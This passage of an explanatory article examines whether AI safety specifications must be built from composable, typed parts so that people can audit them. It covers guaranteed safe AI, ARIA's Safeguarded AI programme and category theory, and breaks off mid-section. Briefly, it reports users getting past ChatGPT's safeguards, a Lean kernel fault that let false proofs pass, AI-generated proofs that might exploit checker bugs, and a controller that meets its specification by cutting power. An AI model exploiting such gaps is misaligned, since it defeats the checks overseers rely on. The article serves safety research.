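# Compositionality and human-auditable specifications of large AI systems

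## What is in an AI system's specification, and why must people check it?

A specification states what a system should do, separately from how the system does it. For an AI system that acts in the world, a useful specification consists of a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Some researchers argue that people can check a large specification only if engineers build it from labelled parts that fit together by fixed rules, a property called compositionality. The argument matters because some proposed proofs of AI safety would assume that the whole specification is correct.

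### How a specification yields a guarantee

Developers rely mostly on tests to check that AI systems are safe, and tests can miss problems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that testers spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of risky systems to show quantitatively that failure is rare enough, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They call the family of approaches that aim at this "guaranteed safe AI".

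A small example makes the pieces easier to see. A town draws its electricity from the national grid, and a battery stands beside the town's substation. Every five minutes an AI controller decides whether to charge the battery, discharge it or leave it alone. The setting has four parts:

- Demand is the power that customers use. It reaches 12 megawatts on a cold evening.
- The lines from the national grid can safely carry 10 megawatts.
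- The battery stores up to 8 megawatt-hours, and takes in or gives out at most 3 megawatts.
- The controller chooses what the battery does.

The load on the lines equals demand plus the power the battery is drawing, or minus the power it is supplying. So the controller has to save enough charge to cover the last 2 megawatts of demand on a cold evening. A safety specification for the controller could require that, on any day, the probability that the load exceeds 10 megawatts in any five-minute interval is at most 1 in 10,000. A town exactly at this limit would have an overload about once in 27 years.

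Dalrymple and colleagues define each piece mathematically. The world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI system will observe. It returns a set because some uncertain events can't be assigned a probability. For example, nobody can say how likely the town's factory is to start a night shift, so the model can include both cases, and the proof must hold for the worse one. The controller is a policy, a rule that turns past observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. Here that number is the worst-case probability of an overload. The verifier computes or bounds the number, and the controller passes if the result is no higher than 0.0001.

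This works even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and they hope that world models will often be simpler than the policies that act in them. They admit that this is an empirical question and that the answer may vary by domain.

The verifier's output can be a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first plan for a programme of that name at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes to let powerful, untrusted AI systems search for certificates while a small, trusted program checks them. One type of certificate it lists is the supermartingale. For the battery, this would be a non-negative risk score for every possible state of the town's grid. The checker confirms that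 the score starts each day at 0.0001 or less, that it never rises on average under this controller, and that it is at least 1 whenever the lines are overloaded. By a standard inequality, the probability of an overload during the day is then at most 0.0001. Finding such a score may take an enormous search, but checking it requires no information about that search.

All of this holds relative to the specification. *Proof assumptions*, in the documentation for CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, gives the example of a proof that covers only network packets of up to 1,024 bytes. The program is safe for those packets, but the proof does not cover longer ones. In the same way, a proof about evenings of up to 12 megawatts does not cover an evening of 13.

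Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If a proof shows that a policy satisfies its safety specification for *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then one should believe that the policy will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If the steps are days and the model is wrong on one day in 1,000, a proof that the lines never overload for a year supports only about 69 percent confidence that they won't. Even if a proof meets the town's target of a 1 in 10,000 risk for the day, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong raises the bound to 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the model.

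They reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least records those beliefs in writing, where regulators and the public can challenge them. That seems right, as long as somebody can read the model.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. The project behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, gives the same warning about formal proofs: "They prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

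Experts can miss a flaw even in a two-line specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test exposed the flaw, but the test relied on examples of right answers, which have to come from someone who knows what the program is for. Lahiri writes that there is no oracle for the correctness of a specification other than the user.

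The battery's safety specification has the same weakness. If engineers later give the controller a switch that disconnects customers, the controller could keep the lines safe by cutting off the town's power and still provably meet the specification.

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Proof shrinks the trusted base from many thousands of lines of code to a number of small, specific pieces, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. In guaranteed safe AI, the trusted base no longer includes the controller or the search for the certificate, which leaves mainly the specification and the checker. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their surrounding assumptions as AI systems produce proofs in bulk. ARIA had already changed course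 by then. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency would broaden its modelling and proof tools instead of paying for specialised AI systems to use them.

The checker deserves some suspicion. On 28 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a fault in its kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects proofs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the fault to get a false statement accepted, even under the strictest checking procedure the manual recommends. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed a different fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

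The software around a proof can fail as well. In spring 2026 a programmer attacked a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) reports that 105 million automated trials found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One let a malformed file crash the archive reader, for which nobody had stated any theorem. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends.

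Still, the checker is easier to trust than the specification. It is small, everyone uses the same one, and engineers can write a second checker from scratch and compare results, although a single proof can exploit separate bugs in both. Each application needs a new specification, and whether it is correct depends on what somebody intended. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a bet that covers both dangers. The bettors predict that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof will pass the strictest check and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds that its statement is subtly wrong or that it exploits a bug.

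### Four things an auditor might do

In an audit, people examine a specification to find out whether its content is what it should be and is true enough to rely on. This involves at least four separate activities.

An auditor may have to *read* the specification, which means correctly saying what it states. For example, if the model records only the average load over each five-minute period, a good reader can say that a two-second surge may never show up as an overload.

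*Predicting consequences* is harder. Suppose that at six in the evening the battery holds 1 megawatt-hour and demand will stay at 12 megawatts for an hour. The battery can supply the missing 2 megawatts for half an hour, and then the lines overload. This isn't written anywhere in the model, so the auditor has to work it out from the battery, the demand and the lines together.

Another task is *finding an error*. Suppose the modeller typed a minus sign where charging should add to the load. In the model, charging at the evening peak now relieves the lines, so a controller with a valid certificate may charge at the worst possible moment. The empty-list specification had this sort of failure, although the reviewers could presumably read both of its lines.

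Finally, an auditor may have to *judge whether the specification fits the world*. The figure of 10 megawatts may come from tests in cool weather, and the lines may carry less in a heatwave. The records of demand may end before half the town bought electric cars. The model can be wrong even if its formulas contain no mistakes, and the auditor can learn this only from measurements or from someone who knows the town's grid.

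Being good at one of these tasks does not make someone good at the others. A logician with no experience of power grids could catch the minus sign but have no opinion about heatwaves, while the opposite might be true of a grid operator with thirty years' experience. Ammann wants auditing tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These should help a good deal with prediction and with finding errors, but they help with judging fit only if the person looking at the edge case knows what the real grid would do.

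A specification is legible when a competent reader can say what it means, predict what follows from it and notice when it is wrong. Many things called world models are not legible. In much current AI research, the term means a representation that a system learns from data to predict what comes next. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that such models predict well but usually leave out operating assumptions and safety limits. They may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, whereas a safety engineer needs to know what happens to this vehicle when visibility drops. A network trained on the town's electricity records might forecast tomorrow's demand very accurately, yet give an auditor no way to look up the battery's capacity. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by the safety they would provide.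 A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, while level 3 requires causal models that human domain experts have fully audited.

### Parts, connections and size

Dividing a specification into components can help an auditor. A component is a piece that people can describe and replace on its own, such as a battery. Its interface is the part that other components can connect to. A battery's interface consists of its power terminals and the signal that reports its charge, while its chemistry stays inside. A type is a label on an interface that specifies what may be connected to it, and a machine can check these labels. The shape of a household plug works similarly, because it prevents people from plugging a lamp into a telephone socket even when they aren't paying attention.

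Proof languages use types in this way. In his lecture *The internals of Lean*, van Doorn (2024) gives the example of a function that accepts only real numbers. If it is given the imaginary number *i*, the system reports a type error. The system also rejects "3 is an element of π" as nonsense. On the town's grid, the battery's charge is an amount of energy in megawatt-hours, and the load on the lines is a flow of power in megawatts. Without types, a computer treats both as plain numbers, so a careless modeller could connect a charge of 8 to an input meant for a load of 8. With types, the computer rejects the connection. Type checking would not catch the misplaced minus sign, because megawatts subtracted from megawatts are still megawatts, and it cannot detect that an ageing battery now holds 6 megawatt-hours instead of 8.

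The town's specification fits on a page, and one patient reader could audit all of it without these tools. The programme is much more ambitious. Dalrymple wants models that connect across subjects, to show for example how a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on a power grid or how a vaccine project changes the course of an epidemic. Ammann's list of systems to model includes firmware for power electronics, weather prediction, drug supply chains and epidemiology. Much of the text would have no human author who already knows it, because Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models to write some of these world models as programs.

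Dalrymple therefore assigns the audit to teams of people. A power engineer on such a team can judge the ratings of the power lines, and an epidemiologist can judge how fast an infection spreads, but neither has special insight into the other's subject. Neither is trained to judge the formula that converts the share of people staying at home into megawatts of electricity demand at six in the evening.

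## Who argues that only composable, typed parts stay auditable, and how does the argument run?

Most people who make this argument work in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects, the processes between them and the rules by which processes compose. They want to build large models from parts that can be audited separately, relying on the rules of composition so that nobody has to judge the whole. A power engineer would audit the model of the power lines, an epidemiologist the infection model, and someone else the formula that connects them.

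The argument is spread across an essay about software and science, several blog posts about a very ambitious plan for AI, and a funding agency's programme document. Together they make a fairly persuasive case, but they give the least support to the step from "people must be able to read it" to "it must come in composable parts".

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest piece is "On compositionality", an essay by Jules Hedges, a mathematician who works on categorical cybernetics, the use of category theory to describe systems that act, receive feedback and respond to control, such as players in a game or learning programs. In a passage quoted in Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols*, Hedges defines compositionality as the design principle that engineers should build a system by composing smaller subsystems and reason about it recursively on its structure.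 To find out what the whole does, they look at what its largest pieces do, then at the pieces of those pieces, until they reach something simple.

Hedges also suspects that interfaces and compositionality are the same thing, because both let people work with an object while ignoring how it was built. A grid operator, for example, can ignore a battery's chemistry.

Hedges treats emergence as the opposite of compositionality. A property of the whole is emergent if nobody can derive it from the chosen descriptions of the parts. Hedges argues that emergence hinders scientific understanding, because scientists work by dividing a system into components and explaining it at a lower level. According to *On compositionality* (2018), a post on the programming-language blog Lambda the Ultimate, Hedges's examples of emergent systems are biology and the game theory that economists use. This poses a difficulty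 for anyone who wants to model epidemics and electricity customers compositionally.

The argument reached AI safety largely through David Dalrymple, who wrote ARIA's first plan and publishes online as "davidad". In his draft *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, online by the end of 2022, he accepts that a useful neural network will always be too large for anyone to fully understand. His plan has people understand a formal model of the world instead. AI systems help people write it, people keep only what they fully understand, and anything the AI does on a large scale has to pass through the model. He calls this factoring the AI's learning through human understanding, and thinks it will probably work for models of the world but not for policies.

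*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, describes the plan's enormous model, which would start at quantum chemistry and work upwards. AI systems would search two million scientific papers for material, and people would check the result line by line. Kolly and Segerie think this complexity almost rules out Python, and that the project would probably need a new language, perhaps one based on category theory.

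Two months later came davidad and Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, published by the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory. Dalrymple's first thesis for ARIA followed in February 2024. With the texts in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. A safety proof takes a model of the world as its "root of trust", so teams of people must audit that model (Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA).
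2. People can audit only what they can read, so the modelling language must make sense to people as well as to proof software (the same thesis).
3. Useful models cross several subjects, and the assumptions of one subject may be illegible to specialists in another (davidad and Lynch).
4. The audit must therefore come in pieces, each small enough for one expert to understand completely (Kolly and Segerie).
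5. Auditing the pieces amounts to auditing the whole only if the behaviour of the whole follows from the pieces and their connections (Hedges).
6. Without that property, methods that work on small systems may fail on large ones (Hedges).
7. Only category theory is mature and broad enough to join such different pieces under one set of rules (davidad and Lynch).

### The step from readable to composable

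The first two premises are hard to dispute, because a proof's value depends so much on its specification. But they only support the need for a readable language. Dalrymple asks for "compositional mathematical artefacts" in the thesis, but he gives interoperability as the reason, since a model of a lockdown has to connect to a model of a power grid. That is a different goal from readability, because a standard interface can connect two models without making the inside of either easier to inspect.

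davidad and Lynch get somewhat closer. They warn that it is hard to have confidence in a model that consists of more than 100,000 lines of "mathematically ill-specified Python code", especially if machine learning is involved. Their complaint is that in many fields the best models have no definition except the programs that run them. If two programs for the town's grid disagree about Tuesday's load, nobody can look up what the model itself implies, because there is no model apart from the programs. They want every model to have an exact mathematical meaning, so that people can compare fast approximations with it.

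This seems right, but the warning about 100,000 lines is a good argument for clear definitions and only indirectly one for composition. A huge system of equations can have an exact meaning and still contain no part that anybody could check separately. Programmers also routinely divide large Python programs into modules.

The appendix to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, much of which davidad wrote, supplies the missing step in the argument. It proposes software that breaks models down in natural ways and lets people build them up through small changes, each "fully understandable by a single human" who is an expert in the relevant subject. Suppose an engineer lowers the battery's capacity in the model from 8 megawatt-hours to 6 because the battery has aged. Another engineer can confirm the new figure from measurements. If the model is compositional, the reviewer knows that the change can affect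 the rest of the town only through the battery's interface, and doesn't have to reread everything else. Otherwise, a formula elsewhere in the model may depend on the old figure, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the page.

One objection in the questions and answers under davidad's draft is that people judge formal statements badly even when these are only a few hundred lines long. He replies that the best formal descriptions may turn out to be "shockingly compact", and that AI assistants can help, although reading what a language model writes about a formal description is no substitute for understanding the description. He also writes that Google's code is highly reliable, and that at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines.

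The Google example, the most concrete of these, suggests that an organisation can divide a huge review among people who each see very little of the whole. However, Google's programmers did this without a language founded on category theory, so the example does not show that such a language is necessary. Google also finds mistakes by running its code, which is a much less attractive method for a model of a pandemic.

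A related worry is that the mathematics meant to make the model readable is itself hard to understand. Davidad wanted to build the model on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that handles uncertainty with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. Kolly and Segerie report an estimate by Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's creators, that only three people in the world fully understood the main series of texts about it. An epidemiologist might therefore struggle to check an epidemic model written in this form. Davidad and Lynch hope to confine the hard analysis to a large but one-off effort by mathematicians, after which modellers could work with simpler rules. This hope is reasonable, since engineers use calculus without knowing how to prove its theorems, but most auditors would have to take the foundations on trust.

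### Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness

The seven premises support three claims of very different strength.

The sufficiency claim is that auditing every part and every connection amounts to auditing the whole. None of these authors states it outright. Hedges comes closest, since reasoning about a system recursively on its structure requires only the parts and how they fit together. Squishy Computer goes further and describes a compositional system as exactly the sum of its parts, which leaves out the connections. The load on the town's lines is a property of neither the battery nor the customers alone, but anyone who knows how they connect can calculate it from both. Someone still has to do that calculation, and Hedges's definition doesn't guarantee that it will be easy.

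Hedges calls compositionality "extremely delicate", and its advocates take its failures seriously. Hedges and the category theorist Matteo Capucci organised a workshop on non-compositionality in complex systems. LocalCharts' *How Naïve Dynamic Programming can Fail* describes the workshop, which centred on four papers about compositional patterns and emergence, one of them by the post's author and two colleagues.

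The necessity claim is that above some size, people can audit only compositional specifications. Hedges writes that compositionality is "strictly necessary for working at scale", because in a non-compositional setting, a technique that solves a problem may be useless when the problem is ten times larger. He says "may", so some techniques could still work at the larger size. Hedges is writing about work in general, and davidad and his colleagues apply the argument to human audits.

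Programmers raised objections early on. A post on Lambda the Ultimate points out that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, uses a command that jumps between distant parts of a program. This causes little trouble because the kernel's developers follow a strict coding style. On this view, compositionality depends on people's habits as well as the language. The post also cites "leaky abstractions", interfaces that fail to hide what lies beneath them, as a reason to doubt that systems divide neatly into compositional and emergent ones.

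Squishy Computer accepts that reliable software needs compositional components, but observes that economies, languages and the internet all grew large with a lot of emergent behaviour. These examples show that people can build and use such systems, but not that they can audit them, and nobody has certified the internet as a whole. The post recommends joining compositional components with protocols that encourage surprises. Such a system would be hard to audit, because the surprises would occur between the components, where no specialist is responsible.

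The claim that category theory is the only adequate basis for such specifications rests on one sentence near the end of the Topos post. There, davidad and Lynch call category theory "the only conceptual technology and intellectual tradition" mature and broad enough for their larger challenge, which is to integrate results from many fields into one patchwork that people can use and that covers systems at a global scale. Even if they are right, a specification for one town's battery could do without category theory.

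The rest of the post is more tentative. Early on, the two authors say only that they expect category theory to be fruitful. They want a framework that specifies, for every kind of model, what a system is, how to compare two systems and how to compose them. It should cover, among other things, smooth change, sudden jumps, random noise and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. When they claimed that only category theory can do this job, nobody had yet shown that it can, and they did not know which categorical structure would work. They conjectured that one framework could handle systems that drift, jump and fluctuate at random, that another could handle actions and observations, and, more speculatively, that a single framework could do both. They warned that their technical approaches might fail and that the programme could occupy a large community for decades.

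### The more cautious version

Dalrymple is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and that paper asks for much less. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and safety specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to build it:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the AI system | None |
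| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rely on intuition and preference |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that domain experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts |
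| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A composition of parts that AI wrote and people audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | A complete account of everything humans might want |

The paper ranks specifications composed of audited parts (level 5) below comprehensive ones that people write by hand (level 6). The ranking ignores difficulty, so it doesn't refute the claim that composition is necessary. Someone could believe that nobody will ever write a level 6 specification for a national power grid, and that level 5 is the best achievable. Still, the paper treats composition as one good option among several, and its definition of an audited world model at level 3 doesn't mention composition.

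Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model should "ideally" be interpretable, and that people should be able to audit it, or its relevant aspects, or else monitor it while the system runs. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability. One way round this is to include everything people might do without assigning probabilities, as the town's model does for the factory's night shift.

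In one respect the paper supports the opposite view, because a whole system can have a clear specification even when one of its parts has none. A self-driving car contains a neural network that recognises pedestrians, and nobody knows how to state formally what counts as recognising one correctly. It is much easier to state that the car must not hit anybody. An auditor who insisted on starting with the parts would get stuck on the network.

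Dalrymple and colleagues do want to divide the proof, and they describe the difficulty as compositional verification without compositional specifications. As a remedy, they cite software that automatically divides the system into components and works out a contract for each one, which is a promise about how the component behaves under stated assumptions about its surroundings. People could then concentrate on the specification of the whole car, and the parts would mainly serve the verifier. The paper's seventeen authors have quite different research programmes, which probably accounts for some of its caution.

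### What became of ARIA's programme

ARIA funded the stronger version through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024. Dalrymple divided it into tools for modelling and proof, machine learning to use those tools, and applications. Category theory was the method for the theoretical part of the tools. His conditions for a good first application favour problems where composition has the best chance of working: scientists should already understand the subject in broad terms, small changes at the start should not swamp the predictions, and the difficulty should be more like "there's just a lot of moving parts".

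Many teams of category theorists worked on formalisms, which David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was to integrate. On 20 November 2025, the mathematician John Baez reported a change of plan on his blog, Azimuth. According to his post, *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, Dalrymple had released all but a few of the teams from the main project to work on whatever they liked. The project would now concentrate on software for programming with categorical concepts, Myers's general theory of how to build systems from smaller parts, and example applications. Baez was an outside observer and apologised in advance for any errors.

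In an interview ARIA published eight days later about the other half of the change, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant for the next round of machine-learning funding would succeed, because ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the programme needed. A colleague asked why they didn't stop the selection, so they did. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to the tools instead.

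Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has stayed on as technical adviser. When ARIA announced the handover, it said contracts, funding and objectives for the teams building the tools would not change. That fits Baez's account if the released teams kept their grants while their work stopped feeding into the main design.

ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, such as power grids and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. The original aim was to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI before risky models became openly available, but AI had advanced too fast for that. A call for teams to build verified security software, or to attack it, ran until 1 July 2026.

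Work on the theory continued. By September 2026, Myers, Capucci, Sophie Libkind, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page account of how the whole system works, according to Azimuth. In April 2026 Capucci and Myers released a paper on combining stability proofs for separate parts of a system. The paper is on the reading list of the programme's new thesis.

In that thesis, from May 2026, Ammann keeps the mathematics but gives a different reason for using it. She calls categorical foundations a "bet", which is a weaker claim than saying that only composable, typed parts stay auditable. The bet is that circuits, program structures and many kinds of scientific model are all diagrams in the sense of category theory, so one system can store and combine them. She compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for most modern databases, and expects AI agents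 rather than people to be the heaviest users. Programs, specifications and proofs would change from text files into structured objects that suit machines.

The human-AI interface therefore has to do much of the work of making all this legible. In 2024 Dalrymple required the modelling language itself to be understandable to people. Ammann wants the interface to bring up the decisions people need to make and keep everything else clear enough for a thorough review, so that a small team can audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents. Composable parts should help, because software can show one part at a time and list that part's connections. But a clever enough interface might also make a less orderly specification readable, which would weaken the claim that composable, typed parts are necessary.

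It would also create something new that auditors have to trust. If the screen shows a battery of 8 megawatt-hours and the stored model contains one of 6, the auditor has approved a different model from the one stored. Davidad's earlier warning about language models applies even more strongly here, since an AI-written summary may be all a hurried reviewer reads.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. By May 2026 it had committed all its money for tools but not all its money for applications, and Ammann was considering another call for applications in 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists the programme under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", formerly "Mathematics for Safe AI". Models of epidemics, the climate and whole economies remain on the agenda for after the work on cybersecurity. No single expert can read these models, so they will be the hardest test of the case for composable parts.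 Ammann suggests that the target for them may have to shift from proving a model correct to checking that it is consistent.

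## What makes a model compositional?

The principle of compositionality comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines it as the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what the expression means. Linguists like the principle mainly because it would explain how people understand sentences they have never seen or heard before. Someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can usually understand "the dog is awake".

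The logician Richard Montague gave the principle an exact form in 1970. Let *m* be the function that assigns a meaning to each expression, and let *F* be a rule of grammar that combines the expressions *e*₁ to *e*ₖ into a longer one. Then *m* is compositional if every such rule *F* has a matching operation *G* on meanings, with

*m*(*F*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₖ)) = *G*(*m*(*e*₁), …, *m*(*e*ₖ)).

On the left, we build the sentence and then interpret it, while on the right, we interpret the words first and then combine the results. In "Caesar conquered Gaul", *F* puts the noun phrase "Caesar" before the verb phrase "conquered Gaul", and *G* checks whether Caesar belongs to the set of people who conquered Gaul.

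For systems, people often put the principle in a slogan: the meaning of A joined to B equals the meaning of A joined to the meaning of B. In symbols:

*m*(A ∘ B) = *m*(A) • *m*(B).

Here A and B are descriptions of two components, such as two passages in a model. The sign ∘ stands for connecting them at their interfaces. *m*(A) is the behaviour described by A that is visible at A's interface. The sign • stands for calculating the behaviour of the connected pair from the behaviours of its two components. The slogan uses "joined" for both signs, which hides the difference between editing a model (∘) and doing a calculation (•).

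### Two parts of the town's grid

For example, let *c* be the charge of the town's battery in megawatt-hours at the start of a five-minute interval, *c*′ its charge at the end, and *p* the power it draws in megawatts, which is negative when it supplies power. Five minutes is a twelfth of an hour, so, ignoring losses, *c*′ = *c* + *p*/12. The meaning of the battery is the set of all combinations of *c*, *c*′ and *p* that satisfy this equation, with *p* between −3 and 3 and the charge between 0 and 8. The meaning of the lines is the set of all combinations of demand *d*, battery power *p* and load *L* that satisfy *L* = *d* + *p*.

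Connecting the battery to the substation forces both components to have the same *p*, so the operation • keeps only the combinations that agree on *p*. Substituting *L* − *d* for *p* gives the behaviour of the pair: *c*′ = *c* + (*L* − *d*)/12, where the load *L* is within 3 megawatts of the demand *d*. If demand is 12 and the load has to stay at 10, the charge falls by a sixth of a megawatt-hour in each interval, so the last megawatt-hour runs out in half an hour, as before. Anyone can calculate this from the two behaviours without examining the battery's internals.

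Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, shows that, as long as parts with the same meaning fit in the same places, a choice of meanings *m* is compositional exactly when replacing a part with another that has the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. Suppose the modeller had recorded only the battery's capacity. Two batteries that each hold 8 megawatt-hours would then have the same meaning, even if one can supply 3 megawatts and the other only 1. On a cold evening, the stronger battery keeps the load at 10 megawatts, but with the weaker one it is at least 11, so capacity alone is not a compositional meaning for batteries.

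People can read some notations that fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chess notation, in which "Nb5" records that a knight moves to b5 but often leaves out where it came from. Readers can work out the starting square because they have followed the game and know where the knights are. This counts slightly against the claim that only compositional texts are readable. But reading this way requires one person to keep track of everything so far, which a team of specialists who each audit one piece of a specification can't do.

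### Modular is not enough

A modular system consists of separate parts that engineers can build, connect and replace. To be compositional, it also needs a rule for working out what the connected parts will do. Squishy Computer describes a modular system as compositional when people can combine its modules without side effects. A program for the town's grid might keep the battery and the lines in separate files that both read and change a shared setting for the air temperature. Engineers could still replace either file, but they could not predict from the two interfaces how the files would behave together, because the files also affect each other through the temperature setting.

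The distinction has a precise mathematical counterpart. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) treat modular design as the ability to build a composite system from components and a way of connecting their interfaces. They use the term "compositionality theorem" for a further result, a method for deriving certain behaviours or facts about the composite from those of the components and the way they connect. They write that such a method isn't always available, and that sometimes the parts yield only some of the behaviours of the whole.

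The question "is this model compositional?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which property composes. Given the meanings above, the load on the town's lines composes, but that is no evidence about any other property an auditor might care about.

Types help with modularity, but how much depends on how strict they are. In *Compositionality*, a talk for software developers, the mathematician Fabrizio Genovese gives the example of a car's petrol tank. The opening accepts any liquid, so a driver can fill the tank with water. A stricter type would prevent this, but stricter types also allow fewer combinations. Looser types make it easier to build prototypes and may lead to more "emerging behavior" later. Genovese calls the right balance an art. Someone designing a language for audits would presumably choose stricter types than someone building a prototype, and accept complaints from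 modellers.

### What category theory supplies

A category consists of objects, processes from one object to another, a way to compose processes, and for each object a process that does nothing. The result of composing several processes must not depend on how they are grouped. Genovese's example is the Earth going round the Sun. "Evolve for one second" followed by "evolve for two seconds" is "evolve for three seconds", and "evolve for zero seconds" does nothing.

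Category theorists describe open systems, meaning systems with connections to the outside, by treating typed interfaces as objects and the systems as processes between them. Two systems compose in sequence if the type at the end of one matches the type at the start of the other. A second operation places systems side by side without interaction.

A functor can link systems to their behaviour. It maps one category to another while preserving composition and the do-nothing processes. Genovese describes a functor that sends each computer program to the function it computes. One program may add *n* by counting up one at a time and another may add *n* in a single step, but the functor sends both to the same function. If the functor sends each system to its behaviour, preserving composition is exactly the equation *m*(A ∘ B) = *m*(A) • *m*(B).

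A battery's terminals don't fit this picture very well, because power flows through them both ways and neither direction is the natural input. Libkind and Myers describe another approach, based on wiring diagrams. A wiring diagram has several inner boxes, one outer box and wires between them. The diagram for the town has a box for the battery and a box for the lines, with a wire labelled "power in megawatts" between them and other wires carrying demand, load and charge to the outer box. A whole diagram can also go inside a box of a larger one, and the rules for doing this make the diagrams into a structure called an operad.

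The diagram is pure syntax, and would be the same for any battery with those terminals. Mathematicians give it content with an algebra, which assigns to each interface the set of systems that have it, and to each diagram an operation that combines systems for the inner boxes into one system for the outer box. A second algebra can do the same for behaviours. A compositionality theorem is then a map from systems to behaviours that gives the same answer whether one connects the systems first or finds their behaviours first.

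This separation could let auditors divide the work. One person could check from the diagram alone that the battery connects only to the substation, while another checks the equation inside the battery's box.

### Composing systems and comparing them

An auditor often needs to compare two models as well as connect them. Suppose engineers have a detailed battery model that gives the power every second, and a coarse one that gives the average over five minutes. Before they use the coarse model, they need to know that it fairly simplifies the detailed one. Libkind and Myers call a comparison like this a map between systems. Their examples include simulations, steady states and Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a score that shows a system is stable, much like the risk score in the battery's certificate.

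Earlier frameworks handled such maps awkwardly. One version of the operad approach could compare only systems with identical interfaces, which rules out the two battery models because only one has readings every second. Another approach allowed different interfaces, but it obscured the wiring patterns and assumed that every interface divides cleanly into inputs and outputs.

The double operadic theory of Libkind and Myers uses a double category, which has one kind of arrow for connecting systems, another for comparing them, and squares that record that a comparison is compatible with a connection. Suppose the detailed battery simplifies to the coarse battery, the detailed lines simplify to the coarse lines, and both simplifications treat the power at the terminals in the same way. The theory then produces a simplification of the whole grid, so nobody has to compare the two complete grids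 from scratch. In the town, this works for average load because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It doesn't recover two-second surges, which the coarse models never contained.

The theory covers systems that feed outputs into inputs, systems that share variables, and diagrams joined at marked points. Libkind and Myers work out two cases in detail, using Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places) and Moore machines (machines whose output depends on their current state). They leave reasoning with contracts between parts to future work.

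ARIA funded this research. Its *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) describes a two-day meeting at which mathematicians began to agree that systems should form one double category and specifications another, with certificates as maps between their meanings. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) quotes the stated aim of the project Myers leads, which is to help stakeholders and experts design "an explainable and auditable model" of the environment in which an AI system works. The theory gives exact rules for connecting and comparing models, but no theorem about double categories could establish whether people find the results explainable.

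### Almost any assignment of meanings can be compositional

Two theorems about language considerably weaken the claim that a language is compositional. In 1983 Theo Janssen proved that changing the grammar can make any assignment of meanings compositional, as long as a computer program could list all the expressions. Every expression keeps its original meaning.

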